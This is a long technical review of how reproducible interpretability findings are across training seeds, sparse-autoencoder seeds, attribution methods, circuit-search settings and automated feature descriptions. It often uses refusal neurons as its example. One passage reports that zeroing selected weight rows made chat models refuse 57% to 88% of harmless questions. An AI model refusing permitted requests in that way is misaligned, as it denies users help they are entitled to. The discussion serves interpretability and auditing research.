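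If researchers match neurons by number across two models trained from different seeds, the correlation between their scores should be near zero within each layer, even if both models contain the same neurons in a different order. Pooling the layers can produce a misleading positive correlation. If 20% of the variance in scores lies between layers and the layer averages repeat across runs, the pooled correlation will be about 0.20 even if no neuron has a counterpart in the other model.

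To compare runs properly, researchers can match neurons by what they do and compare the matched pairs. They can also measure properties that every run has, such as how many neurons it takes to change refusal or which layers contain those neurons.

Unlike retraining, fine-tuning starts from the finished model's weights, so neuron numbers largely correspond between the two models. Cavus and colleagues could therefore look for neuron 4146 of layer 16 in both Gemma and MedGemma.

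### Universal neurons and the matching threshold

The best-known attempt to match neurons across training seeds is by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran five GPT-2 models of the same size but with different initial seeds on 100 million tokens of text, and recorded every neuron's activations. They then correlated each neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other four, and kept the highest correlation from each of those four models.

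The highest of nearly 100,000 correlations could be substantial by chance. Two layers could also carry the same information without any single neuron corresponding to another. Gurnee and colleagues therefore mixed the neurons of each layer in the other model at random, found the highest correlation with any of these mixtures, and subtracted it:

excess correlation of neuron i = average over the other models of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a random mixture)

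A neuron whose best matches correlate at 0.70, against 0.15 for the mixtures, has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met this threshold, as did 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The often-quoted range of 1% to 5% comes from these results.

Most universal neurons were easy to describe. Many responded to a single word, and 18 of the 26 letters each had a neuron that responded mainly to that letter. Whether a neuron had a counterpart depended little on the seed. For universal neurons, the correlation with the best match was, on average, only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one.

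The percentage of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on the cutoff, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled cutoff exists. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied three cutoffs to partly trained GPT-2 small models. The universal share was 11.3% at 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6, so each increase of 0.1 roughly halved it.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, match neurons without using a cutoff. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. The table shows the number of matches between pairs of Pythia models that differ only in seed, before and after training.

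| Model | Neurons | Matched before training | Matched after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

For Pythia-160M, the share is 8.6% by the mutual rule and 1.3% by the excess-correlation rule. Part of the gap may be because Gurnee and colleagues averaged over several other models, while Dravid and colleagues compared one pair. But the mutual rule is also more lenient, since it counts a weakly correlated pair as a match if neither neuron has a better one. It can also be too strict, because if a model has two near-duplicate neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues often found, only one can be the mutual match of a given neuron in the other model.

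Comparisons under the same matching rule are more informative than any single percentage. Training raises the number of matches at every model size, so searching many pairs does not explain all of them. The number of matches grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.68, so doubling the neurons gives about 1.6 times as many matches but lowers the matched share by a fifth.

These studies match neurons by when they are active, which doesn't establish that matched neurons have the same effect. Nandan and colleagues found that silencing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than silencing all the others. Taken literally, this means that a model can lose about 94% of its MLP neurons with little harm, which is surprising enough to need replication. None of the three studies used models with safety training, so they provide no direct evidence about refusal neurons.

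### Autoencoders trained on the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, differing only in their starting weights.

Each autoencoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. To compare autoencoders trained with different random seeds, Paulo and Belrose paired the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. 42% of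 features met both conditions. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of recurring, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

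In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured variation across random seeds using 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the others, and 10% recurred in at most 5%.

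These figures set a lower bound on how reliably one retraining identifies the recurring features. Each feature has an indicator that equals 1 if the feature recurs in a new autoencoder and 0 otherwise. Its total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19. The two extreme groups alone imply a between-feature variance of at least 0.07, so the intraclass correlation is at least 0.39. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging over five retrainings would raise the reliability to at least 0.76. A team therefore doesn't need to train 96 autoencoders to find out which of its features recur.

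Gerasimov and colleagues found higher average recurrence than Paulo and Belrose, but they did not require the encoder vectors to agree, and they used a different model and half as many features. Any of these differences could have contributed to the higher average. Paulo and Belrose found, for example, that larger dictionaries overlap less.

The unstable features mattered little individually. They are active less often than stable features, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one, and this still harmed the reconstruction much less. As a group, however, the unstable features of different autoencoders lay in similar subspaces. A plane has no preferred pair of axes, so two autoencoders can represent the same plane with different vectors. In an artificial dataset with 100 true features, the 20 that lay in a single plane recurred about a quarter of the time, while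 the other 80 nearly always recurred.

About 8% of features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. With about the same number of active features, autoencoders with the older ReLU design had only 0.3% unstable features, compared with 9.8% for the newer TopK design, but they explained less of the variance in the activations (83% instead of 89%).

Autoencoders that reconstruct activations about equally well can still learn different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 2B almost as well as one trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of its features, but only 2% also reached a similarity of 0.7.

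Even a similarity of 0.7 is a weak standard for claims about what a feature does. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model, then separately removed its match from another seed's autoencoder, and compared the changes in the model's output. The second change counted as reproducing the first if the squared difference between them was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. Depending on the model and layer, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed.

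Li also derives the corresponding error at the layer where the features are removed:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their sizes. If the two features are active in exact proportion, ρ is 1 and the error is smallest when r equals c, where it is 1 − c². For a similarity of 0.7 this is 0.51, twice Li's limit. A pair would need a similarity of at least 0.87 to pass at that layer. Many features that count as shared at 0.7 may therefore have noticeably different effects when removed, though later layers could shrink or enlarge the difference.

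### Five respects in which a finding can generalize

Matching individual units is only one way to test whether two models share a mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways a finding may carry over between models and tests some of them on attention heads that attend to the preceding token. The test used nine training seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

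| Respect | What would carry over | Result across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Some component does the same job in each model | Heads with this attention pattern emerged, but Trott did not test their effect on predictions |
| Development | The component emerges at the same stage of training | Held closely |
| Position | It is in the same layer or at the same relative depth | Held only to a limited degree |
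| Relation | It interacts with other components in the same way | No test |
| Configuration | It occupies the same region of weight space or activation space | No test |

The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. Trott tracked how much each model's strongest head attended to the preceding token during training. These curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because any two curves that rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate highly. Even curves from models of different sizes correlated at 0.95.

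The position of the strongest heads varied more. In Pythia-14M, they formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Trott's timing measure uses the strongest head wherever it is, so it doesn't require matching heads across seeds and can give the same result even when the head's location changes.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times per design and matched heads across runs by their attention patterns. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made the heads of deeper models more similar across seeds and hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

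Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads. But they measured the residual stream with an index that ignores rotations, so its figures are not on the same scale as those for the heads.

### Claims about one model and claims about a kind of model

The claim "these fifty neurons drive refusal in the model we deploy" doesn't have to hold across training seeds, because the company will run only one set of weights. It would still be true of the deployed model if a retrained model used entirely different neurons. The claim does have to hold across probe seeds, because they are part of the measurement procedure. After fine-tuning, the team can recheck the same fifty neurons, but after retraining from scratch it has to repeat the search.

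An autoencoder's seed is also part of the measuring procedure, even though changing it means training a new network. A company can deploy a monitor built on one autoencoder and test how well it detects harmful requests, whether or not the same features appear in autoencoders trained with other seeds. But if the company claims that the model itself represents harm through a certain feature, that feature should appear in those autoencoders too.

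This applies even more to claims that a feature is absent. Paulo and Belrose found that many features without a counterpart had clear interpretations, so a single autoencoder probably misses some meaningful features. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one autoencoder should search several before concluding that the model lacks one.

Claims about a kind of model, such as "chat models refuse through a few dozen neurons" or "refusal neurons form in the middle layers", need evidence from several training runs. The sample size for these claims is the number of runs, however many tokens each analysis uses. If a property appears in all of five independent runs, the 95% lower confidence limit for the share of runs that have it is 0.05^(1/5), or 55%. If it appears in all of nine runs, the limit rises to 72%.

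Few developers release several training runs of the same model, as Trott points out, so researchers can mostly test such claims only on small open models such as Pythia. The results may not hold for larger models. For individual neurons there is a reason to doubt that they do, because the share of matched neurons falls as the Pythia models get larger.

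## Variation from the attribution method and its settings

Even with the same model, prompts and seeds, a team can get a different set of neurons by changing how it scores them. For example, it might switch from ablation to a gradient method, or change a setting, such as whether it combines scores by sum or median.

### Why two sound methods can disagree

Two methods may measure different effects. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model follow "an" with a word beginning with a vowel. They removed nearly all other MLP neurons in the same six layers and tested every subset of the six. The table shows the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-word probabilities move from the original ones.

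| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| All except neuron 11888 of layer 14 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only neuron 11888 of layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Two correct measurements can lead to different conclusions about how much neuron 11888 matters. A researcher who restores one neuron at a time would rank it first, but one who removes one neuron at a time would conclude that it hardly matters, because the other five make up for its loss.

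Methods also differ in their baseline, the state with which they compare a neuron's actual activation. Many gradient methods multiply the activation by the gradient of the output. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes such a score as an approximation to the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Attribution patching, which *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to neurons, uses a contrasting prompt as the baseline:

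score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the contrasting prompt) × gradient

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on a harmful request and 2.9 on a harmless version, with a gradient of 0.10. Its attribution score is 0.30 if the baseline is zero, but 0.01 if the baseline is its activation on the harmless version. Yavuz's capital-city neurons showed the same pattern, since they mattered under zeroing but not under patching.

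Patching weights instead of activations can identify different parts of the model. In the instruction-following experiments in *Weight Patching* (2026), patching activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while patching weights identified neurons in earlier layers that feed into those heads.

Correlated neurons also cause methods to disagree. A method that scores each neuron separately gives two near-duplicate neurons almost the same score, but one that adds neurons one at a time may rank one first and the other far down the list, because the second neuron adds little new information. Sparse and dense probes differ in a similar way.

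### Six methods on early models

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. They ranked neurons in three models from 2018 and 2019 (BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R) by how closely the neurons' activations track a part of speech, such as plural nouns. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries of each layer's output vector, not MLP neurons.

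Two of the six methods use simple statistics. Probeless takes the difference between a neuron's mean activation on words with the property and its mean activation on other words. IoU sets an activation threshold and measures how well the words above it match the words with the property. Three others are linear probes with different penalties on their weights: lasso (absolute values), ridge (squares) and elastic net (both). The Gaussian method fits a joint normal distribution and adds neurons one at a time.

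Fan and colleagues took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons and computed their average Jaccard index with the top neurons from the other five methods.

| Method | BERT, average of layers 1, 6 and 12 | BERT, layer 6 | RoBERTa, layer 6 | XLM-R, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.303 | 0.461 | 0.440 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.303 | 0.441 | 0.438 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.289 | 0.425 | 0.420 |
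| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.402 | 0.361 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.175 | 0.321 | 0.299 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.265 | 0.181 |
| Random choice | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

The often-quoted range of 0.09 to 0.27 applies only to BERT. With an average of 30 neurons selected from 768, this range converts to an intraclass correlation of about 0.12 to 0.40. The layer 6 figures convert to 0.40 to 0.62 for RoBERTa and 0.28 to 0.60 for XLM-R.

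Fan and colleagues also report that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons. This is compatible with the lower averages because it describes only the best pairs and is a shared fraction, which is higher than the Jaccard index for the same partial overlap. In BERT, Probeless and elastic net shared up to 66% of their neurons (a Jaccard index of 0.49), lasso and elastic net 64% (0.47), and Probeless and lasso 55% (0.38). Probeless shared at most about 30% (0.18) with ridge or IoU, and less with the Gaussian method. Its five indices average about 0.26, close to the reported 0.269.

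Even the best pair therefore has a chance-corrected overlap of only about 0.65. Lasso and elastic net are expected to overlap, since elastic net includes the lasso penalty. Agreement between Probeless and elastic net is better evidence, because Probeless compares averages while elastic net trains a classifier.

Fan and colleagues propose using agreement between methods as a test of quality, on the hypothesis that neurons chosen by several methods carry more information. But when they trained a new classifier on each method's top 30 neurons in BERT, ridge had the highest accuracy, 0.95, although it agreed with the other methods less than lasso or elastic net did. Probeless reached 0.92 and a random choice of neurons 0.81. A method can therefore disagree with most others and still find informative neurons. The result doesn't prove that ridge is better, because the classifier test favours probes,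 as Fan and colleagues point out. They also acknowledge that several similar methods can outweigh a different one when quality is judged by agreement.

### Comparisons in current models

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of scoring the rows of a model's weight matrices. A row of the gate or up matrix corresponds to what some other researchers count as a neuron. Two of the methods were integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, moving backwards through the network.

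| Rows selected by both methods | Share selected | Jaccard index | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important for ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Least important for ordinary text, Qwen3-8B | 30% | 0.49 to 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| Most important for refusal, four chat models | 1% | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

For ordinary text, Eswar and colleagues report a higher average of 0.63 to 0.68. But that average includes a third ranking, which they made by averaging the other two, so it overlaps with both.

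The strict cutoff only partly explains the very low overlap for refusal. If the scores were normally distributed, sharing 6% to 11% of the top 1% would imply a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.45 between the methods. The methods differ partly in which layers their top rows come from. For hate-related prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's top rows were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of those from integrated gradients were in the first third.

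Agreement was much higher in the Pythia-1B comparison described earlier, where two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons for a grammatical task. The task probably affects agreement. *Matryoshka attribution* scores how well the attention heads and MLP blocks that each method selects reproduce a model's behaviour. On one verb-agreement task, integrated gradients scored 1.25 and a single gradient multiplied by the activation scored 1.21. On addition, the scores were 1.20 and 0.14. A shortcut can therefore seem equivalent to a more careful method on one task and fail on another.

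Shilov and colleagues checked their score, the absolute value of activation times gradient, against neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had linked to addition using a very different method. That method learns which directions in the activations carry the calculation, then selects neurons whose output vectors align with them. Shilov and colleagues took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 for each of four kinds of question.

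| Question | Reference neurons | Recovered | Recovery rate | Shared fraction D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 61% | 0.50 |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 77% | 0.61 |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81% | 0.46 |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93% | 0.51 |

The recovery rates are higher than the shared fractions because a list of 40 can include many neurons that the reference method did not select. For weekdays, 26 of the 40 were not on the reference list. The recovery rate is suitable for screening, where extra candidates do little harm, but claims about exactly which neurons do the arithmetic require the shared fraction.

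Shilov and colleagues also compared eight scoring rules by building groups of neurons from each. They measured coverage, the share of prompts on which some group was both necessary and sufficient for the contribution of at least one layer. Activation times gradient covered 9.9% of prompts. Standardizing the activations or taking the gradient of a different output gave 8.7% to 9.0%, and the gradient alone gave 6.3%. Rules that used only activations covered 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly less than groups with shuffled members (2.9%). The choice of rule can therefore change coverage a great deal, though coverage doesn't show whether the rules selected the same neurons.

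Even with the same attribution rule, results also depend on how scores are combined across tokens. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares taking the maximum, mean and norm of a gradient score over a prompt's tokens in Gemma 3 12B. The three methods gave different distributions of selected neurons, and the maximum seemed to identify culture-related neurons best.

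The most stable attribution method can be a poor guide to importance. In Llama-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues compared row rankings computed from 8 text samples with rankings from 128. Ranking rows by mean activation gave a rank correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for LRP. When they removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important, perplexity rose from 10.6 to 98 with integrated gradients, to 830 with LRP and to about 140,000 with mean activation.

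### Seven configurations of one circuit search

Méloux and colleagues kept the data the same and varied three settings of a single search procedure: how it approximates an edge's effect, how it combines scores over inputs, and what it replaces an edge's activation with. All the approximations belong to the EAP family. Two use integrated gradients (IG), one varying the model's inputs along a path and the other varying its internal activations. The "two-point" version averages only the gradients at the two ends of the path.

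For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits from seven configurations were compared with a median circuit, which for each task is identical to one of the seven. A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which it gives a different answer from the full model.

| Approximation, combination, replacement | Greater-than: edges | J with median | Error | Indirect object: edges | J with median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
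| EAP, sum, corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.417 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.286 | 0.69 |
| IG on activations, sum, corrupted prompt | 17 | 0.098 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| IG on inputs, median, corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.086 | 0.20 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.69 |
| IG on inputs, sum, mean | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 | 7 | 0.182 | 0.72 |
| IG on inputs, sum, mean by position | 33 | 0.298 | 0.41 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.82 |
| IG on inputs, sum, corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.182 | 0.69 |
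| Two-point, sum, corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.419 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.071 | 0.69 |

The lowest values, 0.071 and 0.086, are weaker evidence of near-total disagreement than they appear, because the circuits have only 3 to 33 edges and a single edge changes the index a good deal. The value of 0.071 is one shared edge out of 14 in the union, and a second shared edge would raise it to 0.154. The value of 0.086 is 3 shared edges out of 35, and it could not have exceeded 0.36 because the circuits have 10 and 28 edges.

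Some low values reflect a difference in circuit size rather than in ranking, because the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one. The index of 0.571 on the greater-than task comes from a 16-edge circuit whose edges are all in the 28-edge median circuit. In the version of Llama without instruction tuning, a 448-edge circuit contains all seven edges of the median circuit, but the index is only 0.016.

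Other differences are real, such as on the greater-than task, where the 17-edge circuit from integrating over activations shares only four edges with the median circuit. The effect of a setting also depends on the model. In GPT-2 small, switching from sum to median, or from corrupted values to means, left all 20 edges of the indirect-object circuit unchanged. Results for verb agreement were also more stable, with indices of 0.53 or higher in the instruction-tuned Llama.

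Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and found 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. The circuits therefore all excluded the same nearly 99% of edges, but differed in which of the remaining 464 they included.

The error may be nearly constant because it hardly depends on which few edges the search keeps, not because several different circuits explain the behaviour equally well. On the indirect-object task, circuits with 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 edges all performed poorly, with an error of 0.69, and a circuit with no edges might score about the same. The greater-than circuits did better, with an error of about 0.20, but five of them also have identical errors, so the same doubt applies. Testing empty and random circuits would resolve it.

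The measured error also depends on the settings. Two configurations found the same six edges for the indirect-object task, but their errors were 0.69 and 0.82, presumably because the evaluation filled in the missing edges differently for each.

### How strongly to corrupt the prompt

One way to produce the corrupted run for patching is to add random noise to the prompt's token embeddings. Méloux and colleagues tested nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. The circuits changed as the noise grew, and agreement between them varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2.

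A possible explanation is that weak noise rarely changes the model's answer and strong noise nearly always does, while at intermediate levels the outcome depends on the particular draw. Redrawing intermediate noise at the same amplitude could therefore change the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues argue that changing the amplitude changes the experimental question, because the components that transmit a small disturbance may differ from those that transmit a large one. Researchers can therefore treat repeated draws at one amplitude as a random facet and average over them, but they should report the amplitude as part of the finding. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing a range of amplitudes, which would show whether a circuit holds across the range or only near one amplitude.

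### What disagreement means

Methods may disagree because one or both are in error, because several explanations are equally good, or because the methods measure different quantities. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish these cases using terms from causal inference. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question, an estimator is a procedure that approximates it from data, and an equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish.

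If two methods estimate the same quantity, their disagreement is at least partly error. More data would reduce random error, and results from Eswar and colleagues give a rough idea of how much it contributes. When they scored rows of Llama-3.1-8B on two different text collections, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.92 for LRP and 0.97 for integrated gradients. If the methods estimated the same quantity and differed only through the choice of text, their scores should correlate at about √(0.92 × 0.97), or 0.94. The correlation between the methods was 0.65. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from the methods themselves, either because one or both are consistently biased or because they measure different things.

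Agreement between methods can still help to remove errors. Removing the rows that both methods placed in the bottom 30%, about 20% of all rows, raised perplexity only from 10.6 to 10.7. Removing the same number using integrated gradients alone gave a perplexity of 39, and using LRP alone gave 340. However, a row that only one method selects isn't necessarily a mistake. Eswar and colleagues report that the rows only LRP marked as unimportant were also safer to remove than LRP's full selection, with a perplexity of 28, though there would be fewer of these rows.

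Another possibility is non-identifiability, where the evidence cannot single out one explanation even with unlimited data. In a small example, the six neurons for "an", keeping only neurons 11888 and 3846 gives a KL divergence of 0.07, almost the same as keeping all six. But keeping only 3846 and a third neuron, 14182, also does fairly well, at about 0.2. A claim that one particular pair performs the task would therefore be too strong, however many prompts support it. By contrast, removing one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

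Eswar and colleagues argue that refusal is redundant too. They used each method to find rows that promote compliance with harmful requests more than with harmless ones, then set the top rows to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows picked by either LRP or integrated gradients raised refusal of requests about hate and crime to at least 82%, although the two methods picked almost entirely different rows. Zeroing random rows in the same layers did not reproduce the effect. For crime, refusal averaged 26% across three random sets, compared with 93% for LRP's rows.

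This is good evidence that many small edits can make a model refuse, but weaker evidence about how the original model refuses. The edited models also refused 57% to 88% of harmless questions that merely sound harmful, up from about 30%. There may be many ways to make a model overcautious, even if it normally refuses through a specific mechanism. Eswar and colleagues say they did not test whether any set of rows is necessary.

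Méloux and colleagues note that non-identifiability would be expected to cause high instability in circuits. But instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since finite samples and poor approximations can also cause it. To narrow down the cause, researchers can first check each fast score against the exact effect it approximates, at least on a shortlist. If both scores are accurate but select different sets, researchers can test both sets with the same intervention. Sets that do equally well, and much better than random sets of the same size, suggest redundancy. If each set does well only under the intervention its method approximates, the methods are measuring different quantities.

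### Random facet or named method

The choice of attribution method or setting can count as a random facet when the alternatives estimate the same quantity, as with different numbers of integration steps or different gradient approximations to the same patching effect. Averaging over such choices reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they share. If there is enough compute to run exact patching on a shortlist of neurons, comparing the approximations with its results is better than taking a majority vote among them.

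When methods estimate different quantities, their average is hard to interpret. The neuron with scores of 0.30 and 0.01 would average 0.155, which is neither the effect of zeroing it nor the effect of swapping in its value from a harmless prompt. In this case the method is part of the claim. Another team can repeat and check the claim that zeroing these fifty neurons lowers refusal on these prompts. Saying that the neurons "drive refusal" implies that any reasonable method would select them, so disagreement between reasonable methods counts against it.

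In the earlier invented example, five wordings and four samples gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.82 with a single method. Suppose that 0.15 of the neuron variance of 0.40 is actually an interaction between neurons and methods, which the team could not detect with only one method. The coefficient is still 0.82 for claims about that method, but only 0.25/0.4875, or 0.51, for claims about methods in general. Averaging over three methods would raise the latter to about 0.65 if the other errors stayed the same.

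Some researchers care less about uniqueness than about whether an edit or a monitor works. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a shift towards pragmatic interpretability, and argue that predicting when success in one setting will carry over to another still requires causal analysis. Eswar and colleagues accept a set of rows for a particular edit if those rows have the intended effect and random rows in the same layers do not. A team that only wants a model to refuse more often can therefore use either method's rows and test the result. But an auditor who wants to confirm that refusal has been disabled cannot rely on one method's list, because the model may still refuse through other mechanisms after those neurons are silenced.

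## Variation in descriptions of what a unit responds to

After selecting refusal neurons, a team usually wants to describe what each one responds to, such as "requests for weapons". Producing these descriptions is a further measurement with its own sources of error. Models have so many units that researchers leave most of this work to other language models.

### How a model writes and scores a description

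Researchers run the model under study on a large body of text and collect the passages on which a unit is most active. A language model called the explainer reads these passages, usually with the active tokens marked, and describes in a sentence what they have in common. A second model, called the scorer, reads the description and predicts how active the unit will be on other passages. The description's score measures how closely these predictions match the real activations. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) traces the method for language models to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 used GPT-4 to describe the roughly 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL.

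The description and its score can vary separately. If neuron 812 responds to several kinds of harmful request, the explainer might write "requests for weapons" after seeing one set of ten passages and "requests for help with break-ins" after seeing another. Even if the explainer writes the same description both times, the score can change because the scorer is tested on different passages.

### Four scores and four pipeline choices

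In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues estimated reliability coefficients for such scores directly. Their units were sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-160M and in Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with 100 to 267 features per condition. They used four scores:

- **Simulation** is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
- **Detection** measures how well the scorer separates passages that activate the feature from passages that do not, as an AUROC.
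- **Fuzzing** is similar, but some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.
- **Purity** starts from the scorer's ratings of how clearly each passage expresses the described concept. It measures how well the feature's activation ranks the passages that express the concept above those that don't.

The researchers varied one pipeline choice at a time. They used four text collections, five random draws of example passages, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini) and four wordings of each description. For each draw, they picked ten passages at random from the 100 that activated the feature most. The table gives the intraclass correlations.

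| Choice varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Text collection | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
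| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

Rewording the description that the scorer reads hardly affects simulation and detection scores. The text given to Pythia and Apertus stays the same, and so do the activations, so this result provides no evidence that a finding would survive reworded prompts. Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases that it later scored, which may have made them easier for it to recognize as equivalent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia instead, the coefficients for simulation and detection stayed near 0.8 or above, but purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

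The low values for text collections are harder to interpret, because a feature can respond to different things in different kinds of text. The explainer described one Pythia feature as responding to bacterial species when given general web text, and to computer viruses when given source code. Both descriptions may be correct. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two collections of general web text, where a feature is less likely to respond to different things.

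### What a negative coefficient means

An intraclass correlation, like a variance component, can have a negative estimate even though its true value cannot be negative. This happens when features' average scores differ less than expected from the scatter within each feature. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes this as an unlucky estimate, most likely in small samples. Chance is a weak explanation for Apertus, because the 95% intervals for both simulation and purity lie entirely below zero.

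A more likely explanation is that whole draws shifted up or down together. Van der Ben and colleagues used a formula that assumes no such shifts. Liljequist and colleagues show that if there are shifts, the formula estimates

(σ²(f) − σ²(d)/k) / (σ²(f) + σ²(d) + σ²(e) − σ²(d)/k)

where σ²(f) is the variance between features, σ²(d) the variance between draws, σ²(e) the remaining variance and k the number of draws. This can be negative even when features do differ. The mean simulation scores show large shifts:

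| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

For simulation on Pythia, the variance between draws is about 0.057, and the variance between features' scores within one draw averages 0.072, so a coefficient of −0.02 implies that σ²(f) is about 0.009. If only the order of the features matters, the reliability is 0.009/0.072, or 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.04 for simulation on Apertus, 0.12 for purity on Pythia, and 0.01 for purity on Apertus. The scores are therefore still very unreliable under redrawing, but they are not less consistent than chance, contrary to van der Ben and colleagues' description of the simulation scores.

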